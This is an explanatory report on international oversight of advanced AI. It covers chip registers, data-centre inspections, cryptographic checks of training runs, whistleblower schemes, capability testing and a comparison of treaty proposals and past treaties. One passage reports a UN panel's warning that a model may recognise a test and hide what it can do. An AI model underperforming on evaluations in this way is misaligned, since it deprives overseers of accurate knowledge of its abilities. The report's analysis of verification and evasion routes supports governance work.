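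Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, just over five weeks after he set the deadline. He said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI. Governments can take up the framework at the UN's second dialogue in New York in May 2027 and at an AI summit in Switzerland in June. Britain will host the G20 summit in Manchester that December, about a month after Guterres's one-year deadline.

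## How a body could check compliance

The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call wanted an institution that could "enable verification", but did not explain how. Any agreement with inspections or a ban needs a way to verify compliance. Inspectors would have to find out where the most advanced chips are, what computations they are running and what the resulting models can do. They would also have to look for undeclared projects.

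In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed how well states could check compliance with several kinds of agreement. They concluded that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common purpose, but not yet rules about what data centres compute. They thought states could probably verify those rules after five years of serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to check even then.

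### Why proposals count chips

Suppose that one advanced chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft bans training. A thousand chips need 29 days. (MIRI's own figure for sixteen chips was two years, because it assumed a faster rate, which an H100 can sustain only with less precise arithmetic.)

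Anyone who wants to break such a rule quickly therefore needs many chips, which are much harder to hide than code or data.

### From the factory to the data centre

Making advanced AI chips depends on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and just three makers of fast memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could therefore follow each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored data centre. Members would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Tracking chips this way needs no new technology, but no international body keeps a register of them yet.

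The register would miss chips that companies had already bought. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At the rate assumed above, about a thousand of those could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month.

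Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the location of computing power among the things parties could verify now or soon. But the Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General, warns that developers could evade location checks by renting computers abroad, so the register would have to cover nearly every country with large data centres.

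Governments have begun to cooperate on the supply of chips, though mostly to protect it from rivals. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not, and China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed groups. A treaty register would need records from all these countries.

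### Declared and undeclared sites

Members would also have to declare their data centres and what they planned to use them for. Under one system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computers would confirm that the developer had done so before granting access. The Board considers the system technically feasible. It would work less well for developers that own their computers, because no separate company would check them.

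Inspectors could start visiting data centres without waiting for better technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often take their place. Governments may allow extensive access if they want an agreement badly enough. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Those inspectors could recognise the missile they were looking for, but inspectors in a data centre could only count chips and trace cables.

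Undeclared sites are even harder to check. Satellites can find most large data centres because these buildings have unusual cooling equipment for their size. Small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings and use about as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide even quite large sites. Their estimate of the size at which detection begins to fail relies on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

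If members track every new chip, they have to search thoroughly for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, a secret project could not easily replace or add to its chips, and would fall further behind each year unless its methods improved.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

As training methods improve, producing the same model takes fewer chips. The table assumes the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI's researchers cited. It shows how many chips could produce a model in one year of training, for a model that originally took 10²⁴ operations and for one that originally took 10²⁷, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty.

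| Years after the agreement | Model that first took 10²⁴ operations | Model that first took 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 chips | 79,000 chips |
| 1 | 26 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 1 | 980 |

At first, only an enormous data centre could produce the larger model. Four years later, fewer than a thousand chips could do it. This would be within the rule, because the training would take only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eightieth of the limit. The body could lower the limit to match, but would then have to find much smaller sites.

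An agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ would have the second problem from the start, because 79 chips are very hard to find. It would have to rely far more on the chip register than on searches.

Threefold a year is near the middle of the published estimates. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited an estimate that costs fall tenfold every two years, which is 3.2-fold a year, although it measures cost rather than operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The 79,000 chips in the table would fall to 10,000 in about three and a half years at the slowest of these rates and in fifteen months at the fastest.

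These are past averages, and a small secret project might not benefit as much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work showing that several of the most important improvements have different effects at small and large scales. But progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

### Checking a calculation without seeing it

Inspectors could check a declared training run by reading the developer's code and data, but those are the secrets that companies and governments most want to protect. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the run while keeping them hidden:

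1. During training, the chips or devices attached to the network produce a "cryptographic commitment" to the code, data and model. This is a short string that works like a fingerprint. It reveals nothing about the original, but it will not match if the developer later substitutes something else.
2. The developer sends the encrypted original to a neutral data centre, which the parties have built together and guard together.
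3. Computers there confirm that the original matches the fingerprint, and then test whether it followed the rules.
4. The parties learn the result of the test and nothing else.

The neutral data centre could repeat a sample of the training instead of all of it. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the record, a random sample of 60 segments would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. Chips do not always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, so the software would need to distinguish harmless differences from cheating.

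A developer's record could be accurate but incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests comparing the declared work with the total amount of computing at the site, estimated from measurements such as power use. If a thousand chips ran for 29 days and the developer accounted for only 6 × 10²³ operations, inspectors would ask what the chips were doing for the other 40 per cent of the time.

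None of this is ready for use between rival states. Some Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the output. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every attack by a state, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using it to prove compliance still requires research and development. Adding better features to new chips would take several years, and a government might suspect that a foreign chipmaker had added a hidden means of spying on it.

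External devices look more promising because inspectors could attach them to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months of focused work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such device, which would fingerprint all the data going in and out of a group of chips. The fingerprints would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips had been used for, but someone would still have to check whether the use was allowed.

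So far the experiments are small. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current in one Nvidia H200 chip, including when the chip was secretly training a model while supposedly serving one to users. The engineering firm Amodo, which supplied the equipment, is also preparing a pilot on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. These projects are a useful start, but a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the companies are describing their own work.

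The computer scientist Mark Daley doubts that better technology will be enough. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he argues that even a narrow compliance report can reveal more than intended. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if a rival combines the reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with more capable AI. The inspected country will therefore want to disclose less, which leaves the other side less certain and makes it demand more access.

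That is a serious problem for sensors that send detailed readings to a foreign government. The neutral data centre would reduce the problem by releasing only a verdict, though a long series of verdicts would still reveal some information. Daley wants the parties to test how much information each method leaks before they adopt it, and to let the inspected country see what inspectors have collected.

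### Testing what a model can do

Under the Finnish and Norwegian call, states would meet when AI crosses a capability threshold. Records of chips and electricity could show that a developer had carried out a very large training run, but not whether the resulting model could, for example, break into a power company's computers. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the model and an agreed set of tests. They would also need proof that the model they had tested was the one in use, and a cryptographic commitment could provide that proof.

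Government institutes already test models with the developers' permission, so this method works now in a limited way. Passing a test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or given the model the right tools. The model may also have recognised the test and hidden what it can do, as the UN's scientific panel warned in July. Examining the model's inner workings would help, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques inadequate for verifying them.

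The results can also go out of date without any new training. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question. A model judged safe in March might therefore cross the threshold in June because its owner had given it more computing power, and a limit on training would not prevent this either.

Tests can also be too easy. Suppose states have agreed to meet when a system can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, but the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours. Once a system completes nearly all the tasks, inspectors cannot tell whether its limit is 18 hours or 180. They would need to write longer tasks, try them out on people and agree on the scoring, while systems kept improving.

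States could deal with some of this by changing the threshold, so that they meet when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability instead of waiting until a test demonstrates it. That would give them more warning, though some of the meetings would be unnecessary. It would also give developers a reason to help write better tests, because a company with a harmless model would want to prove it.

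Compute thresholds would still help inspectors decide which models to test, since they cannot test every model. But a body that relied on these thresholds alone would miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

### Staff who report violations

People who work on a secret project know what it is for, which satellites and power meters cannot show. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but cannot say how effective they would be.

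Scher, who catalogues 28 ways of checking limits on AI research, suggests secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

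Large projects are much more vulnerable to informants than small ones. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them will. If ten people know, the chance is 18 per cent. The real figures would probably be lower, because the leaders of a secret project would choose people they trusted, and a state could threaten every employee's family.

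Reports from staff matter most for a ban on research, because the other methods would detect little of that research. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

Informants will also become less useful if AI systems do most of the research, since a project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few. Scher notes that these systems would be easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. At declared sites, however, inspectors could watch them much more closely than would be acceptable with people.

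### How long it would take

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about verification built into AI hardware. Optimists expect it to cost tens of millions of dollars and reach production at scale in two years, while pessimists think a version good enough for rival states is impossible. Harack and colleagues are closer to the optimists. They expect that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, even if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

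Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Arms control was already well established at the time, and he thinks verification for AI is needed sooner than that.

The optimists mostly estimate how long engineers would need, but governments may need longer. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley explains that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, not the result of a scientific measurement.

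IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. American and Chinese researchers have also begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published the day after the Bridgetown summit, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for research and testing that both countries can trust.

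This work would cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than a large data centre, so it would be worth funding even if the pessimists are probably right. Governments also need not wait for every method to succeed. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. An AI agreement could likewise begin with new chips and the largest data centres, where inspectors could start work soon.

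## How the proposals compare, and how treaties have fared

The table lists the main proposals in order of date, together with the bodies that governments have set up or signed up to.

| Date and proposal | Trigger for action | Members | Strongest power | Means of checking | Means of enforcement | Fate by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, Good's UN machine | Rival machines | United Nations | Run the most intelligent machine | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody took it up |
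| 1970, Good's association | A small chance of the machine | Not stated | Discuss | None | None | Nobody founded it |
| 2000, Joy's relinquishment | Dangerous research | All states | Forbid research | Inspections, reports by scientists | Not stated | No treaty |
| 2007, Hughes's agencies | Breach of an agreement | All states | Inspect and regulate | Surveillance across borders | Sanctions, then force | Not created |
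| 2011, Goertzel's AI Nanny | Any threatening technology | One party or leading governments | Build a machine to police the rest | Surveillance by the machine | The machine's robots | Not built |
| 2013, Wilson's treaty | Experts' finding of concern | All states | Suspend research | Oversight of researchers | National law | No treaty |
| 2018, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation | None | States, with outside experts | Recommend standards | None | None | OECD adopted principles instead |
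| 2023, OpenAI's agency | Compute or capability threshold | Not stated | Inspect and restrict | Inspections, audits, tracking of compute | Not stated | Altman still supports it |
| 2023, Trager's certification | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Willing states | Certify countries | Audits of national regulators | Trade barriers | Not created |
| 2023, MAGIC | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Any state | Build alone, forbid others | Cloud companies, checks between members | National bans, no chips for outsiders | Not created |
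| 2024, network of safety institutes | A new model or joint exercise | Ten founders | Test models | Tests, mostly with companies' consent | None, except under EU law | At work |
| 2025, UN scientific panel | Yearly, with extra briefs | Forty experts | Advise | Published research | None | First report in July 2026 |
| 2025, UN dialogue | Yearly | UN members | Convene | None | None | First met in July 2026 |
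| 2025, MIRI's draft | Training above 10²² FLOP | United States and China, then others | Forbid | Chip register, inspectors, intelligence | Sanctions, then force | Draft only |
| 2026, MacAskill's project | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Nine founders, then others | Build alone, forbid others | Data centres in several countries | Kill switches, divided model | Draft only |
| 2026, WAICO | None announced | 29 founders | Convene | None announced | None announced | Signed, not known to be in force |
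| 2026, American and Chinese channel | Serious incident | Two | Warn | None announced | None announced | Agreed, without public criteria |
| 2026, Finnish and Norwegian call | Capability threshold | UN members | Open, perhaps inspect | Open | Open | 32 states and the European Commission signed |

Governments have agreed to only five of these eighteen arrangements. These five let officials and scientists study AI, test it, talk about it or warn each other, but give them no new power to stop a developer. Scholars, campaigners and company leaders wrote all the stronger designs. In 1946, by contrast, the United States government proposed the Baruch Plan.

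Most proposals since 2023 call for action only above a threshold, which would exempt ordinary software. They differ on what should happen above it. OpenAI's leaders would let several projects continue under inspection, MAGIC would allow one, and MIRI would allow none until scientists had solved the problem of control. Much of this disagreement is about whether inspectors could recognise a dangerous system in time.

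In general, the more control a body would have over the leading AI projects, the more it needs the United States and China. An advisory body can begin without either. The UN panel went ahead despite an American objection, and would have done so even if China had objected too. A certification scheme can also begin without them if its members buy enough AI to matter to developers. MacAskill's laboratory needs the United States but not China, and MIRI's ban needs both.

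### The 2022 review of treaties

Most of the stronger proposals would need a treaty. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on treaties in other fields. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the work took ten years and that the team searched eleven databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

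Those studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is the measured effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty seems to improve something by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points, the Z-statistic is 2.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were in the opposite direction. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was associated with less. They suggest that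 repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

Outside trade and finance, the only feature of treaty design that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines on a country or expulsion from the treaty's institutions. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed enforcement as a planned comparison, so they did not pick it after seeing a striking result.

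This is discouraging for the Finnish and Norwegian call, the Paris Call and the framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown, which rely mainly on transparency, testing and shared reports. It favours Trager's certification plan, which includes a penalty and works through trade.

But the evidence is weaker than the review's title suggests. A Z-statistic depends on how precisely an effect is measured as well as how large it is. An improvement of 1 per cent with a standard error of a quarter of a point has a Z-statistic of 4, twice that of the 10 per cent improvement above. Economists have decades of trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, which may partly explain why trade treaties did so well. Security treaties are much harder to study, because nobody can count the wars they prevented. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have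 few countries outside it for comparison.

Drafters also choose which treaties include penalties, and governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. That would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is an exception to the finding on environmental treaties. According to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*, every UN member had joined within about twenty years, and countries had phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and use of the chemicals it covers. But the protocol fits the finding on enforcement, because its members may not trade those chemicals with countries outside it.

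Treaties from smaller negotiations also had larger effects. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says the more effective treaties were negotiated by fewer than about five countries. He and Hoffman think that countries at large conferences may weaken a text until all of them can accept it. This seems to favour an agreement between the United States and China, but the review left out treaties between only two countries, so it offers no direct evidence about a treaty like that.

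The team also found larger effects when researchers measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating may change governments' behaviour more than the legal duty does. If so, the talks that Guterres wants could be useful even if they produce no treaty. But governments might also sign because they have already decided to change, in which case the negotiations would deserve less credit.

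### How long earlier organisations took

The table below shows how long it took to found three organisations that proposers often cite. The last column shows when a new body would be founded if it took as long, counting from the Finnish and Norwegian call of 21 September 2026.

| Organisation | First step | Start | Time taken | At the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | May 2030 |
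| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Negotiations, about 1980 | April 1997 | About 17 years | About 2043 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Villach conference, October 1985 | 1988 | About 3 years | About 2029 |

The dates for the atomic agency come from the IAEA's *History*. Its first inspection rules came in 1961, and at the same pace an AI agency would have its first rules in late 2033 at the earliest.

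The chemical weapons organisation took much longer to create but was better prepared. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts twelve years of negotiations before diplomats adopted the convention in September 1992. A fact sheet on MR Online (2020) traces the discussions in Geneva back to 1968, 29 years before the organisation opened. While governments ratified the convention, a preparatory commission wrote the detailed procedures, so inspectors could start work within months of the convention taking effect.

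The climate panel's start can also be dated in different ways. According to the International Science Council, scientists at Villach, Austria, agreed that greenhouse gases could warm the earth by several degrees. EBSCO dates the idea of the panel to 1987, a year before its founding. The panel published its first report in 1990, about two years after governments created it. The UN's AI panel was similarly quick, publishing a preliminary report 21 months after governments agreed to set it up.

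This average is too optimistic because it includes only organisations that opened. It leaves out the Baruch Plan and the inspection system for biological weapons, which were never put in place. Inspection can start very quickly when a state cannot refuse it, but no one could force it on the United States or China. The Security Council ordered Iraq to accept weapons inspectors in April 1991, just after Iraq had lost a war, and the first team arrived the following month.

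Forecasts of AI differ by far more than these founding times. In February 2026 Altman thought early superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Experts cited by MIRI's researchers gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI taking over AI research. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which predates most recent progress, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

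If Altman is right, even an organisation founded as fast as the IAEA would come too late. If the danger arrives in 2033, the organisation would exist but might have no inspection rules. If the danger arrives in 2047, governments could take as long as they did over chemical weapons and still finish four years before it.

### Before the danger is clear, or after

The men who met at Lake Como in 1972 thought it was too early to act, and governments have usually waited for a disaster before acting. Gas had killed nearly 100,000 people in the First World War before governments signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical weapons in war.

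But governments have sometimes acted early. They promised in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, before anyone was known to have stationed one there. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that the chemicals it limits were causing the hole in the ozone layer. Both agreements required fairly little sacrifice, because missiles on the ground could already reach their targets and chemical companies could develop substitutes to sell. A company that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute of similar value, although specialised AI might replace some of the income.

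The IAEA's history gives some support to each side. When states negotiated its statute, only three of them had nuclear weapons, and "nonproliferation" was not yet a policy term, according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*. The agency proved useful for stopping the spread of weapons, even though its founders had barely defined that task. They had also told it to promote nuclear technology, hoping that civil and military uses would stay separate. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

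Delay raises the chance that superintelligence arrives before an inspectorate is useful. Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 years, and that an inspectorate needs seven years to become useful. The chance that superintelligence arrives first is 29 per cent if governments start now, and 50 per cent if they wait five years for better evidence. The extra evidence would have to improve the inspectorate a great deal to justify the wait.

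Governments can also found an organisation early and give it new duties as they learn more. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September, states had adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect a month later. They moved this quickly partly because the IAEA had existed for 29 years and had already published guidelines on such reports. Without the accident, though, they might have left the guidelines voluntary.

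After the break-in at Hugging Face, the leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian call had no such organisation ready to take on a new duty. Adding duties after an accident also works only if people can survive the first serious accident and learn from it. Those who expect an intelligence explosion doubt that this would be possible.

### Whether weak bodies grow

Supporters of the UN panel and dialogue can argue that powerful institutions often start small. Sceptics answer that a weak body takes the place of a strong one, because it lets governments appear to have dealt with a problem.

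The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty growing stricter over time. Governments began in 1985 with a convention that set no limits on any ozone-depleting chemical. Two years later they agreed to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 they decided to phase them out. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The decision binds every member, so governments do not need a new treaty each time the science changes.

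Other bodies grew more slowly. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a convention on tobacco in 2003. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, they added a protocol against illicit trade in 2012, which came into force in 2018. The IAEA took forty years to develop its present system of safeguards.

GATT took even longer. Governments signed it in 1947 as a temporary arrangement while they planned a stronger International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organization, so countries used GATT for 47 years before they replaced it with the World Trade Organization, whose rulings were binding. The United States later weakened the system by blocking the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019, a country that loses a case has been able to avoid a final ruling by appealing to a court with no judges.

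The Geneva Protocol, by contrast, hardly grew. It let states make and store chemical weapons, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. Governments did not sign a ban on possession, with inspectors, until 1993, 68 years after the protocol. Something similar could happen with autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks to 2028, Berliner Zeitung reported.

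The climate panel replaced a weaker advisory group of scientists. International organisations had set up that group after the Villach conference, according to the website of the American environmental group EDF. Governments then created the panel and took part in it themselves. *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the panel's founding, notes that this gave policymakers a direct way to influence its work. It also made the findings harder for them to ignore. The IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that the General Assembly decided to begin negotiating a climate convention after the panel's first report in 1990.

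The panel thus helped start negotiations rather than replace them, but the results were weak. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries and came into force in 2005, seventeen years after governments founded the panel. The United States never ratified it. The country also left the later Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

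Clear cases of a weak body taking the place of a strong one are hard to find, because nobody knows what governments would otherwise have done. The trade and nuclear examples suggest that the sceptics sometimes reverse cause and effect, because governments had failed to create the International Trade Organization and Baruch's authority before they settled for something weaker. The UN's advisers also found little interest in a powerful AI agency before governments set up the panel.

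The sceptics have a better argument about speed. Of the bodies that grew, only the Montreal Protocol became much stronger within five years, and it had a voting rule that let its members act quickly. The UN's panel and dialogue have no such rule. Governments have time to add one if superintelligence is decades away, but if it could arrive by 2033, they would need to set out in a new institution's founding agreement how it gains stronger powers.
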